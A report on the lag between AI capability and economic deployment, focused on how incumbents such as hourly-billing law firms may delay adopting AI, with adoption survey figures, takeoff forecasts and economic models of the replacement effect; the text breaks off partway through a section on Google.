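# Incumbent Incentives and the Lag Between AI Capability and Economic Deployment

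## The question: why capable AI may go unused, and why forecasters care

An economy can take years to use what a new technology already makes possible. For artificial intelligence (AI), the *deployment lag* is the time between AI being able to do a task profitably and AI doing most of that task in the economy. Part of the lag is preparation, since firms have to train staff and reorganise work. Another part may arise because the firms and professions that decide whether AI does a task often earn their living by doing it without AI. How much of the lag comes from this conflict of interest matters to anyone planning for AI's effects on jobs and growth, and to forecasters estimating how fast AI itself will improve.

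Contract review, in which a lawyer checks a client's draft agreement for risky or missing clauses, shows the problem on a small scale. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, describes a lawyer who charges $600 an hour and can use AI to review four contracts in the time one used to take. Suppose one contract used to take an hour. If the lawyer keeps billing by the hour, each contract now brings in $150 instead of $600, and the lawyer needs three more contracts to earn as much as before. A flat fee between $150 and $600 per contract would suit both sides if the lawyer has enough work, because the client would pay less per contract and the lawyer would earn more per hour than before.

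The potential loss of revenue grows with the size of the job. WJLTA's *Beyond the Billable Hour*, a law and technology journal article, cites research by the law professor Nancy Rapoport and Joseph Tiano, founder of Legal Decoder. In their example, AI cuts a document review for a lawsuit from 40 hours to 8, and the firm's revenue from that review could fall by 80 percent even as the client gets a better result. The 80 percent is theoretical and applies if the firm keeps its hourly rate and finds nothing else to bill. Still, a partner who does this calculation has a reason to delay adopting AI.

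### Capability, adoption and deployment

People who argue about whether AI "has arrived" in a field such as law often mean different things. *Capability* is what an AI system can do at a stated level of reliability when someone uses it for a task. The level matters because software that catches nine risky clauses in ten may be good enough for a routine confidentiality agreement but useless for a merger. *Adoption* means that a person or firm has begun to use AI at all, however little. *Deployment* means that AI does a task in ordinary production, in place of or alongside the people who did it before.

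With invented dates, the contract case might run like this:

| Year | Event | What it marks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An AI system can review standard supply contracts as reliably as a junior lawyer, and at a profit | Capability; the deployment lag begins |
| 2 | A few lawyers at the firm use AI to draft emails and summarise cases | Adoption |
| 5 | The firm puts every incoming supply contract through AI, and a lawyer checks the result | Deployment at this firm |
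| 11 | AI does most of the supply-contract review in the economy | The deployment lag ends |

The lag here is ten years. A survey in year 2 would count the firm as a user of AI, although its contract review had not changed. A visitor in year 5 would find the work transformed and might assume that the rest of the profession had changed too, when that was still six years away. If the system in year 1 had needed so much checking that it cost more than the junior lawyer, the capability would have existed but the lag would not have begun, because nobody would have been passing up a profit.

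In practice, adoption is less orderly. Lawyers may use AI for their emails well before it can review a contract, and the two sides of a transaction can adopt it at different times. According to WJLTA, companies' in-house legal departments have been ahead of their outside law firms in adopting AI since 2022.

Forecasters have run into the same confusion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes three points in time: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is integrated into widely used products and workflows; and when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore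 both be right.

### Incumbents, entrants and what the customer pays for

An *incumbent* is a firm, profession or department that already earns its income from the work AI could do. In contract review, incumbents include the law firm, the legal profession as a whole, and the department within the firm whose budget depends on junior lawyers' hours. An *entrant* is a firm new to the market, with no income there to lose. Either can be any size, so a very large software company that begins to sell contract reviews is an entrant, and a two-person law office is an incumbent.

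The *revenue model* is the unit for which the customer pays, such as an hour, a procedure, a user account or a result. It determines who benefits when AI speeds up the work. Even with the same software, an entrant that sells legal reviews at a flat price keeps the time AI saves, while a firm that bills by the hour passes the savings on to the client unless it raises its rate or finds more work. The client's own legal department, which is not clearly an incumbent or an entrant, benefits from faster review because it spends the legal budget rather than earning from it, though individual lawyers there may still fear for their jobs.

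### Takeoff, effective compute and compute-centric forecasts

Forecasters use *takeoff* to mean a period of rapid change as AI approaches and passes human ability, but the word has two meanings that are easy to confuse. *Capability takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from being able to do a modest share of cognitive work to being able to do all of it. *Impact takeoff* is the period in which AI's effect on the economy goes from noticeable to transformative. Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) focuses on capability takeoff and gives a median estimate of about three years. A takeoff that short can still be smooth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which rises continuously but very steeply.

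*Effective compute* is physical computing power ("compute") multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Training an AI system takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and more efficient algorithms get the same result with fewer. A developer who uses ten times as many operations, with algorithms twice as efficient, raises effective compute twentyfold. The number of operations depends on how much the developer spends and how many operations a dollar buys.

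A *compute-centric forecast* derives AI capability mainly from the growth of effective compute. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute developers would need to train an AI that can do all cognitive work, then projects when they will have that much. Some forecasts use the computing capacity of the human brain as a reference point, though estimates of that capacity differ by orders of magnitude. The method is attractive because its main input is measurable and has grown steadily. Sarma and colleagues estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Davidson's version adds the *research loop*, in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI that results speeds it up further.

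Such a calculation does not directly include law firms, partly because of how it defines capability. Davidson counts the tasks that AI could "readily" do, meaning that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their workflow and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. This condition is sensible for measuring what AI can do, but it leaves out a firm's reluctance to prioritise the change. A reluctant firm could keep AI off its contracts for ten years without affecting the measured capability.

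### The argument in five steps

The case that incumbents will slow AI down is usually made in pieces. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Incumbents control much of the deployment of AI.
2. Many of them lose by deploying it.
3. Entrants and customers cannot quickly get round them.
4. AI progress depends on wide deployment.
5. So takeoff is slower than models without lags predict.

Each premise can fail on its own, and the contract case gives some reason to doubt the first three. A law firm controls how its own lawyers work, but not whether a small business owner pastes a lease into a chatbot instead of calling a lawyer, so the "much" in the first step needs to be measured.

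Whether incumbents lose is also less obvious than the arithmetic of the 40-hour review suggests. LawFuel's *From 40 Hours To 4*, a trade-press account of large American firms, reports that average profits per equity partner rose 14 percent, to $3.59 million, as firms raised their rates and widened the scope of their work. A firm that can do this loses nothing by using AI. *Less Hours Worked & Fewer Lawyers Needed*, an article on the legal news site Above the Law, doubts that this can last. Drawing on a 2026 report on the American legal market, it concludes that higher rates and lower costs will not close the gap between what firms expect from AI and what clients may soon demand. That warning is about the future, so it does not contradict the current profit figures, but it remains unproven that the firms with the most pricing power will lose by using AI.

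Clients have begun trying to get around incumbents. Thomson Reuters' *The 2000 Hour Problem*, a post from a company that sells legal software, describes clients moving work from the largest American firms, which charge over $1,000 an hour, to smaller ones that average around $600. That saves money, but a smaller firm that bills by the hour is also an incumbent, and AI threatens its revenue in the same way. Clients bypass incumbents more fully when they bring the work in-house or buy it from an entrant at a flat price.

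The claim that AI progress depends on wide deployment differs from the others because it concerns AI developers rather than the markets they sell to. It is plausible, partly because developers need money for chips and customers are one source of it. But AI could keep improving at full speed even if incumbents controlled deployment, stood to lose from it, and were hard to bypass. If every law firm in the world kept AI away from its contracts for a decade, an AI company could still use its models to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models.

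Davidson expected something close to this. The report anticipates no large lags in AI research or chip production because neither deals directly with the public, so both face fewer regulations and less backlash from customers who distrust AI. If that is right, the first three steps still support the conclusion that impact takeoff will lag behind AI's capabilities in law and similar work, but they don't show that capability takeoff will be slow. Inferring slow AI progress from slow deployment also requires the fourth step.

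Sarma and colleagues note that some people find the combination of fast progress and slow deployment particularly worrying, because outsiders would see little of what was happening inside the laboratories until a developer decided to release it. An official who watched only the legal market, for example, would conclude that not much was going on.

### Where the debate came from

The question took its present form in June 2023, when Davidson published the takeoff report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Davidson listed as a limitation that the model assumes no lag between developing AI and deploying it. This omission was deliberate, and in the full text, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that impact takeoff is probably the more important question but is harder to forecast because more factors influence it. Davidson also allows that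 the model could err in either direction. Regulations and safety concerns could keep capable AI out of the economy, then give way gradually over many decades. Or delays could shorten as AI advances, in which case impact would grow faster than capability did.

Davidson also roughly guessed the size of the gap. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the draft report, puts capability takeoff at around three years. It puts the time from actual deployment in 20 percent of economic tasks to deployment in more than 95 percent at around ten years, assuming the AI reliably does what people intend. The post gives three reasons for the difference: new technologies typically take decades to show up in growth figures, people will be wary of handing decisions to AI, and the workers and organisations that AI is about to replace will try to block it. Only the last reason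 is about incumbents defending their income, and Davidson did not say how many of the extra years it accounts for. The post says Davidson was not confident about the estimate as a whole.

Later in 2023, Trent Kannegieter reviewed the report and gave five arguments for longer timelines, including shortages of good training data and a possible war over Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips come from. Kannegieter did not challenge the research loop, but one of the five arguments bears directly on the fourth step: if automation adds less to economic output than Davidson assumed, there is less money to invest in AI research and chips, and AI improves more slowly.

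## How much capable AI is going unused

A law firm may leave contract-review software unused because it is not good enough, it costs too much, a rule forbids it, or the partners would rather keep the work. Only the partners' reluctance and some of the rules involve incumbents protecting their income. Any estimate of how much incumbents slow AI deployment therefore has to separate these reasons, which are hard to tell apart from outside the firm.

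### Four reasons for leaving AI idle

Software that does well on a test can still fail at work. In a test of contract review, for example, the sample contracts are tidy and the person marking the test knows the right answers, but in practice a clause may be risky only because of something the client promised a supplier last year. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, reports that AI raised productivity by about 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials but by 15 to 30 percent in field experiments, where people do their ordinary jobs. More than 70 percent of the experiments covered simple, well-defined tasks, so the gains on messier work could be even smaller.

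Using AI can also be unprofitable even when it can do the task. Besides the software, a firm must pay for *complementary investment*, which is the redesign, training, data work and equipment needed to make a new technology profitable. A law office that reviews six supply contracts a year may never recover the cost of setting up a system for them.

Rules can hinder the use of AI even where it would work and be profitable. Some rules, such as a requirement that a qualified person check prescriptions, protect the public. Others protect the income of the people who do the work, and many do both.

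Finally, the people who decide whether to adopt AI may not want it. For example, a law firm partner could lose 80 percent of the revenue from a document review by using it.

The deployment lag begins only once AI can do the real task at a profit, so it excludes any period when AI fails at the task or costs too much. It does include the time a willing firm spends retraining its staff, so a long lag does not prove that a firm is reluctant.

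One way to tell the reasons apart is to hold the task fixed and compare buyers whose incentives differ. For a standard supply contract, the patterns would look roughly like this:

| Obstacle | Who would use AI for the review | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the real task | Almost nobody, whatever their incentives | Better AI |
| Cost | Buyers with many similar contracts, however they earn their money | Cheaper systems or more contracts |
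| Rules | Buyers outside the reach of the rule | A new rule |
| Unwillingness | In-house legal departments and flat-fee firms, but not hourly firms of the same size | A different revenue model, or clients leaving |

In-house departments have been ahead of outside law firms in using AI since 2022, as WJLTA noted. This is consistent with law firms being unwilling to use it, but there are other possible explanations. In-house lawyers may see more contracts of the same kind, which makes AI cheaper to set up, and they know their own company's business, which makes the AI's mistakes easier to catch. A better comparison would be between two outside firms of similar size in the same state, one billing by the hour and the other charging a flat fee.

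Asking the firms themselves is less reliable. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) explains that the US Census Bureau now asks businesses that do not use AI why they don't. But a partner who is worried about billable hours can truthfully answer that the software makes mistakes and leave out the worry about billable hours.

### What the adoption figures count

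Surveys differ widely on how far AI has spread, mostly because they count different things. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article about a tracker kept by Goldman Sachs, reports the latest Census Bureau figure. Gallup published its third-quarter figures in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and McKinsey surveyed companies for *The state of AI in 2026*.

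| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, reported December 2026 | US businesses that use AI in any business function | 25 percent |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53 percent |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work every day | 16 percent |
| McKinsey, August 2026 | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37 percent, unchanged |

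The Census Bureau's figure gives a bank and a corner shop equal weight, whereas Gallup counts people, many of whom work for large organisations. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports, using Census data, that 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment. It also reports that workers sometimes use AI when their firm has not adopted it, and that firms sometimes adopt AI when their workers do not use it. Gallup's 53 percent includes people who use a chatbot only once every few months.

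Comparisons over time need similar care because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services", and now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). TechInformed, a technology news site, puts the old series at about 10 percent before the change and the new one at about 18 percent by the end of the year. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) cites a similar gap between the two questions, 7 percent against 17 percent. Much of the apparent rise from the old 10 percent to the latest 25 percent, in about a year, is therefore due to the change in wording.

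On the new question alone, adoption still seems to be speeding up. It rose from 18 percent at the turn of the year to 19.8 percent in early May, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*, and then to 25 percent. Lichtenberg reports that adoption is now 2.3 points higher than businesses predicted six months ago. In May almost 40 percent of businesses in the information sector used AI, but only about 14 percent of retailers did. Retailers do not bill by the hour, so small scale or a lack of suitable tasks seems a likelier explanation for their low adoption than a revenue model that penalises speed.

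The lag is longer if one counts the work AI does rather than the businesses that use it. The share of American businesses using AI has risen about five percentage points in the seven months since May, and at that pace half would be using it by late 2029. But TechInformed reports that 57 percent of the firms using AI in at least one of the Census Bureau's 15 business functions use it in no more than three. If the typical user has AI in three functions, a fifth of the total, then with a quarter of businesses using AI, it is present in about 5 percent of functions across all businesses. If every business adopted AI at the same depth, that figure would reach only 20 percent, and most of the deployment lag would remain. Even these figures may overstate AI's use, since a business that has AI in marketing may only be using it to draft the occasional post.

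Two other findings don't necessarily show that AI is going unused. Bonney and colleagues found that, of the firms that use AI, 66 percent use it to help people with their tasks and only 2 percent have cut jobs. AI that works alongside people still counts as deployed. McKinsey's flat 37 percent may mean that most AI use is too shallow to affect profit, but a firm that uses AI heavily and passes all the savings on to its customers would also report no effect.

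By one measure, AI has spread unusually fast. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, compares generative AI with earlier technologies, dating each from its first mass-market product. Overall use of AI grew faster than use of the personal computer or the internet, although at work it only kept pace with the PC. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which studies how people use the AI model Claude, draws on this work and reports that the internet took around five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. It attributes the speed partly to AI running on equipment people already have and being usable by anyone who can type. This rapid uptake makes general resistance to new technology a poor explanation for the lag. But Bick, Blandin and Deming measured how quickly people began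 to use AI, and a firm can take years to rebuild its contract review around a chatbot that an employee can try in a minute.

### What AI could do and what people use it for

Cost alone can keep much of what AI can do from being used. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* summarises an MIT study of computer vision, software that recognises things in images. The researchers identified 414 tasks in the American economy that this software could in some way take over. They asked people who did the tasks how accurate the software would need to be, estimated what a system that accurate would cost, and compared this with the wages it would save. About 80 percent of the tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23 percent, measured by pay, were also worth automating.

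The researchers give the example of a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6 percent of their work, so software that did all of it would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The bakery's decision not to buy it is financially sound and doesn't reflect opposition to AI. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers. The researchers estimated that if suppliers sold systems to whole industries as a service, AI would be cheaper than people for as much as 88 percent of the pay for such tasks.

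These percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The study used wages from 2022 and assumed that each application would need costly customisation. A general-purpose model that follows written instructions avoids much of that expense, though firms still have to prepare their data. The method remains more useful than the numbers because it includes the cost of making a feasible application profitable, which most later comparisons leave out.

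In March 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published one such comparison. Its researchers started with a US government database of the tasks in around 800 occupations, and with ratings of those tasks that Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if that would take additional software, and 0 otherwise. The researchers then looked for the feasible tasks in records of how people use Claude at work, and counted a task as covered if it turned up often enough. A covered task gets full weight if Claude does it with little human involvement and half weight if Claude only helps. Each task also counts in proportion to the working time it takes. Anthropic calls the result *observed exposure*.

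In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94 percent of tasks, and Claude covered 33 percent. Part of the 61-point gap comes from how the second figure, observed exposure, is measured rather than from capable AI going unused. The measure gives less weight to tasks Claude helps with than to tasks it does alone. Suppose a job is half writing reports and half answering queries, and AI could speed up both. If everyone in that job had Claude's help with every report and let it answer every query alone, observed exposure would be only 75 percent. The measure also excludes work people do with ChatGPT or other competing systems.

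Other features of the measure have the opposite effect. A task can count as covered even if most people in the occupation still do it by hand, as long as enough others use Claude for it. The feasibility ratings are too cautious in one respect, because they date from early 2023 and don't reflect what newer models can do. They are also too generous, because they concern speed, and a high score does not mean that the work would be accurate enough or worth paying for.

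Usage records also don't show why a task is missing. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully feasible, yet Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it. The company mentions legal constraints, software requirements and human checks as general reasons why use might fall short. Another possible reason is that some doctors earn a fee from the appointment. One could separate the effect of the fee from that of the law by comparing practices in the same state that charge per visit with those that receive a fixed sum per patient.

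Anthropic (2026) has since surveyed about 9,700 Claude users and linked their answers to their use of Claude. Respondents put the share of their work that AI could do above observed exposure but below the theoretical ratings. Asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, they most often named work that needs judgement and a grasp of the situation. People with at least 15 years' experience put AI's share of their work about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year did. If respondents are right, AI would fail at some of the tasks that make up the gap between 94 and 33 percent. But they may not be impartial about their own jobs, and they are not typical workers. About 30 percent were in computing and mathematical occupations, which make up 4 percent of American employment.

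*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, examined records of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to organisations. The amount of text it produced grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had adopted it by June 2025, the amount grew about fourfold. For each unit of text produced in June, these firms added about three units by March, and all customers together added about six. About half of the growth therefore came from firms that were already users, and a survey that counts adopters would have missed that half.

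Use accelerated in early 2026 among old and new customers at the same time. If the main constraint had been how slowly each firm reorganised itself, use should have accelerated at different times in different firms. Chatterji and colleagues infer that something affected customers generally, and better AI is an obvious candidate.

The pattern of adoption points more towards complementary investment. Public companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise had median revenue of about $2.3 billion, against $210 million for those that did not, and had tended to invest more in research and organisation beforehand. Large firms were also more likely to adopt the product, but used it less per employee. These records cover a single product and do not include how firms used the text it produced, so they cannot show how much of the firms' work AI was doing.

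### The argument that the abilities are missing

In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), the AI podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues that people mostly use diffusion lags to excuse the models' weaknesses. Companies hire people all the time, even though they can't easily tell in advance who will be good and a bad hire is expensive. An AI that truly matched a human worker would be easier to take on. It could read the company's files within minutes, and once one copy had proved itself, the company could add more without risking a bad hire. Because companies still make little use of AI, Patel concludes that it must lack abilities that human workers have. He also points to AI companies' revenue, which was tiny compared with the tens of trillions of dollars a year that knowledge workers earn.

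This challenge is useful because without it, anyone can explain away any amount of non-use as a lag. In terms of the four reasons, Patel attributes most of the gap to failure on the real task.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagreed on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He accepted that the models had limits but argued that diffusion also takes time. A lone developer can start using Anthropic's coding tool immediately, while a large company has to put it through legal and security reviews. Amodei sells the tool, so he has a motive to blame the delay on customers. Still, comparing the two buyers is the right kind of test because both are adopting the same AI.

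Anthropic's own use of AI is also informative, because the company has strong reasons to use its product. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. Output per person had risen, but human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

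This case supports both sides. An eager, expert buyer gets a great deal of work out of AI that other firms could also buy, so gaps in AI's abilities cannot fully explain their slower progress. But if employees need to read what the agents write, the agents are not yet the trusted colleagues that Patel has in mind. Other companies report that preparation matters too. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, people said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

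Part of the disagreement is about whether to classify the same problem as a lack of investment by firms or a lack of ability in the model. Appel and colleagues found that the tasks for which businesses used Claude most tended to be the more expensive ones, which suggests that price was not holding them back. Complex uses seemed to be limited by a lack of context, meaning the background information a model needs to do the job well. Some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise to supply it, so this looks like a shortage of complementary investment. Patel could reply that a new employee picks up the same background by asking around, so a model that needs the firm to prepare it is missing an ability. Both descriptions are fair, but they lead to different forecasts, because a better model could remove the obstacle everywhere at once, while data projects proceed firm by firm.

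Another weakness of the comparison with hiring, especially for incumbents, is that it assumes the employer wants the work done faster. A law firm that bills by the hour would be less keen on a recruit who finished a 40-hour review in 8 hours. Quick hiring shows that firms can absorb new workers who add to their income, but it is little evidence that they would absorb workers who reduce it. Patel's argument is strongest for employers that keep the savings, such as a company's own legal department.

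Patel now expects the missing abilities much sooner. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel forecast that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change.

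If this forecast is right, the hiring argument can soon be tested fairly. Once AI has the abilities of the best lawyers, law firms should adopt it about as readily as they hire people, and firms that bill by the hour should adopt it no more slowly than their clients' legal departments. If those firms are still well behind in the early 2030s, gaps in AI's abilities will not explain the delay.

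## Why an established firm can gain less than a newcomer from the same technology

A firm that charges a flat price keeps whatever AI saves it, so it has no reason to prefer slow work. It may still gain less from AI than a newcomer would, because part of the new profit would replace profit it already makes. Economists now call this the *replacement effect*. Arrow (1962) made the argument in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, about inventions that cut the cost of production.

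### The replacement effect in numbers

Suppose only one firm may review leases in a region. At $100 a review it has no customers, and each dollar off the price sells another thousand reviews a year. In symbols, P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of reviews in thousands. Each review costs the firm $60 in staff time. Its best price is $80, at which it sells 20 thousand reviews, makes $20 on each, and earns 400 thousand dollars a year. (At $79 or $81 it would earn 399.)

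AI then cuts the cost of a review to $40. The firm's best price falls to $70, and it sells 30,000 reviews at a profit of $30 each, earning $900,000. AI raises its profit by $500,000.

In a neighbouring region with the same demand, many firms review leases, and competition has pushed the price down to their cost of $60. A newcomer that alone has the AI can charge just under $60 and take the whole market. It sells 40,000 reviews at a profit of about $20 each, for a total of about $800,000. The newcomer would rather charge $70, but then the old firms would undercut it.

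The monopolist ends up with more profit than the newcomer, 900 against 800, but it already had 400, so it gains only 500. This smaller gain changes its decision only if adopting AI is fairly expensive. If data work and checking cost 600 a year, the newcomer adopts and the monopolist doesn't. Below 500 both would adopt, and above 800 neither would.

The size of the improvement matters too:

| AI cuts the cost from $60 to | Monopolist's gain | Newcomer's gain | Difference | Newcomer's gain divided by monopolist's |
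|---|---|---|---|---|
| $59 | 20.25 | 40 | 19.75 | 1.98 |
| $40 | 500 | 800 | 300 | 1.60 |
| $10 | 1,625 | 2,025 | 400 | 1.25 |

Arrow proved that this pattern is general. The difference in gains grows with the improvement until it equals the monopolist's old profit, here 400, and then stops growing, but it shrinks relative to what is at stake. The replacement effect therefore better explains why incumbents ignore modest improvements than why they ignore AI that does most of the work for a fraction of the cost. The effect also never makes an incumbent's gain negative, whereas a firm paid by the hour can lose money by working faster.

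Arrow's innovator has exclusive control of the invention and either uses it or charges other firms a royalty, but most AI is for sale to anyone. If every firm in the competitive region buys it on the same terms, the price of a review falls towards $40 and customers get most of the benefit. Those firms still adopt AI, because a firm that had to keep charging $60 would lose its customers. The protected monopolist doesn't face that risk, so it can take its time weighing its gain of 500 against the cost of adopting.

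### What changes when a rival can enter

Arrow's result applies only to a monopolist protected by barriers to entry. He wrote that a temporary monopoly should count as closer to competition if new firms can enter with innovations of their own.

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed how much this matters. Suppose an entrant will adopt the AI if the monopolist doesn't. The entrant would charge just under $60, earn $800, and leave the monopolist with nothing. The monopolist would earn $900 by adopting the AI itself, so the AI is worth $900 to the monopolist and $800 to the entrant. The monopolist would earn more because it could charge $70 with no rival in the market, while the entrant would have to stay below the $60 at which the old firm could still sell.

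Real threats of entry are usually less certain than that. Let *p* be the chance that an entrant takes the market if the incumbent does nothing, and suppose that adopting AI removes the threat. Without AI the incumbent expects 400 × (1 − *p*), so adopting is worth 500 + 400*p*. This value rises from Arrow's 500 when there is no threat to Gilbert and Newbery's 900 when the threat is certain. The incumbent values the AI more than the entrant does once *p* passes 75 percent, but it can have reason to adopt at a lower *p*. If adopting AI costs 600 a year, the incumbent breaks even when *p* is 25 percent.

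So incumbents delay adoption where few new firms enter the market, and moderate competition may be enough to end the delay. How easily new firms can enter law or medicine is a separate empirical question.

Gilbert and Newbery's result depends heavily on several assumptions, including certainty about who wins. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* places their model among those in which an arbitrarily small lead lets a firm pre-empt its rival and still behave as a monopolist. The economist Jennifer Reinganum pointed out that when research is uncertain, the entrant may fail, in which case a successful incumbent has only replaced its own monopoly. Uncertainty therefore brings back part of Arrow's effect.

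Salant (1982) argued in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that the result also depends on nobody being able to transfer the patent later. If firms can trade it, an entrant that is better at developing the technology always wins the race.

An incumbent may also buy a technology and leave it unused. Take the case in which using the AI costs 600 a year, and suppose its owner will sell exclusive rights to one bidder. An entrant would bid up to 200 a year, the 800 it would earn minus the 600. The incumbent would bid up to 400, because owning the rights protects its present profit. It would then leave the AI unused, since using it would bring in only 900 − 600 = 300. Pre-emption would keep out the entrant and also keep AI out of production. Incumbents can't buy exclusive rights to a chatbot that anyone can subscribe to, but they may be able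 to get exclusive control of data or of the route to customers.

Arrow considered a cheaper way of making the same product. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that his ranking can reverse when the innovation is a new product, so that a monopolist gains more than a newcomer. The newcomer has to compete with the old product, while the monopolist can set both prices. In the paper's model, the ranking reverses only if the new product is better than the old one. An incumbent law firm might therefore welcome AI reviews that are better than a lawyer's and neglect ones that are worse but cheap.

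### Disruption, loyal customers and waiting

Established firms can also be slow to adopt a technology for reasons unrelated to replacing their own profit. These reasons call for different remedies and predict delays of different lengths.

Changing systems can interrupt the work a firm is already selling. *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions* (Holmes, Levine and Schmitz, 2012) counts the profit on lost or delayed sales as a cost of adoption. If installing AI stops the lease monopolist's work for three months, it loses 100, a quarter of its yearly profit of 400. A firm in the competitive region loses almost nothing because it was barely making a profit on each review, and the newcomer loses nothing because it has no output to interrupt.

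Disruption and the replacement effect therefore both discourage adoption most in a protected incumbent, so comparing incumbents with entrants can't separate them, but looking at timing can. Disruption costs the firm less if it switches in a slack month or runs the old and new systems side by side, and the losses end once the switch is complete. Under the replacement effect, the old profit of 400 a year would be a reason for caution in any month.

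Clayton Christensen, a professor of business, gave a different account in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), arguing that well-run firms can miss a new technology because they listen to their best customers. Early versions are often cheap but not very good by those customers' standards. The incumbent improves what its customers are asking for, while an entrant sells the cheap version to people the incumbent hardly serves. By the time the new product is good enough for the best customers, the entrant is well ahead. In the legal market, software that misses one risky clause in ten would be of no use to a large company negotiating a merger, but it might help a shopkeeper who would otherwise sign a lease unread.

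In Arrow's account the monopolist judges its interests correctly, while in Christensen's the firm may be passing up something that would have been profitable in the long run. When important customers ask for AI, Christensen's firm is likely to respond quickly, but Arrow's monopolist can take its time if those customers have nowhere else to go.

A firm may also be right to wait. Suppose it costs 100 to connect AI to a company's records this year and will cost 50 next year, because better tools are on the way. Once connected, the AI saves a fixed amount every year. By waiting, the company gives up one year's saving and cuts its bill by 50. It should wait if the yearly saving is below 50. With a saving of 30, the project would pay for itself within four years if the company started now, so an outsider might well call the delay irrational. Yet the company comes out 20 ahead by waiting. (This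 ignores interest, which would make waiting slightly more attractive.)

Such a delay is temporary. If the cost keeps halving, waiting a second year would cut it by only 25, less than the 30 the company would save by using the technology that year, so the company should start after one year. Even a company that would save just 10 a year should start after three years, when the cost has fallen to 12.5.

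Entrants can have the same reason to wait as incumbents, and competition can make waiting a mistake for either. In *Preemptive Patenting under Uncertainty and Asymmetric Information*, Hsu and Lambrecht model an incumbent that doesn't know exactly how much a rival would have to invest. Even a small chance that the rival will patent first gives the incumbent a reason to invest as soon as it would break even, earlier than it would otherwise choose.

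The falling price of AI seems like a strong reason to wait before adopting it. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The decline starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

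But these are running costs, which a firm pays as it uses the AI. Suppose AI does work worth 40 a year, and running it costs 13 this year and 1 next year. A firm that starts now gains 27 this year and 39 next year, while a firm that waits until next year gains only the 39. The firm that starts early still pays the lower price later, so a falling running cost is no reason to delay once the AI's work is worth more than it costs to run.

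It becomes a reason only when it lowers a *sunk cost*, one the firm can't recover. If cheaper AI can write the software that connects it to the company's records, the connection may cost 50 next year instead of 100, and the earlier calculation applies. A company that buys its own servers, or signs a three-year contract at today's price, has also turned a running cost into a sunk one. Most chatbot subscribers have done neither. Their real startup costs are more likely to be training and data work, and the 13-fold and 5-fold estimates are weak evidence of how fast those costs are falling. Roodman and Bye warn that benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

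### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google is a natural test of these ideas because it had the technology early and had much income to protect. Its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, but had not made either generally available when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google earned its money mainly from advertising, much of it next to search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly might leave fewer places for advertisements.

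Google was also close to Arrow's protected monopolist. A federal court ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in general search through exclusive agreements that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. In its later opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) repeated its finding that these agreements had also reduced other companies' incentive to invest in search.

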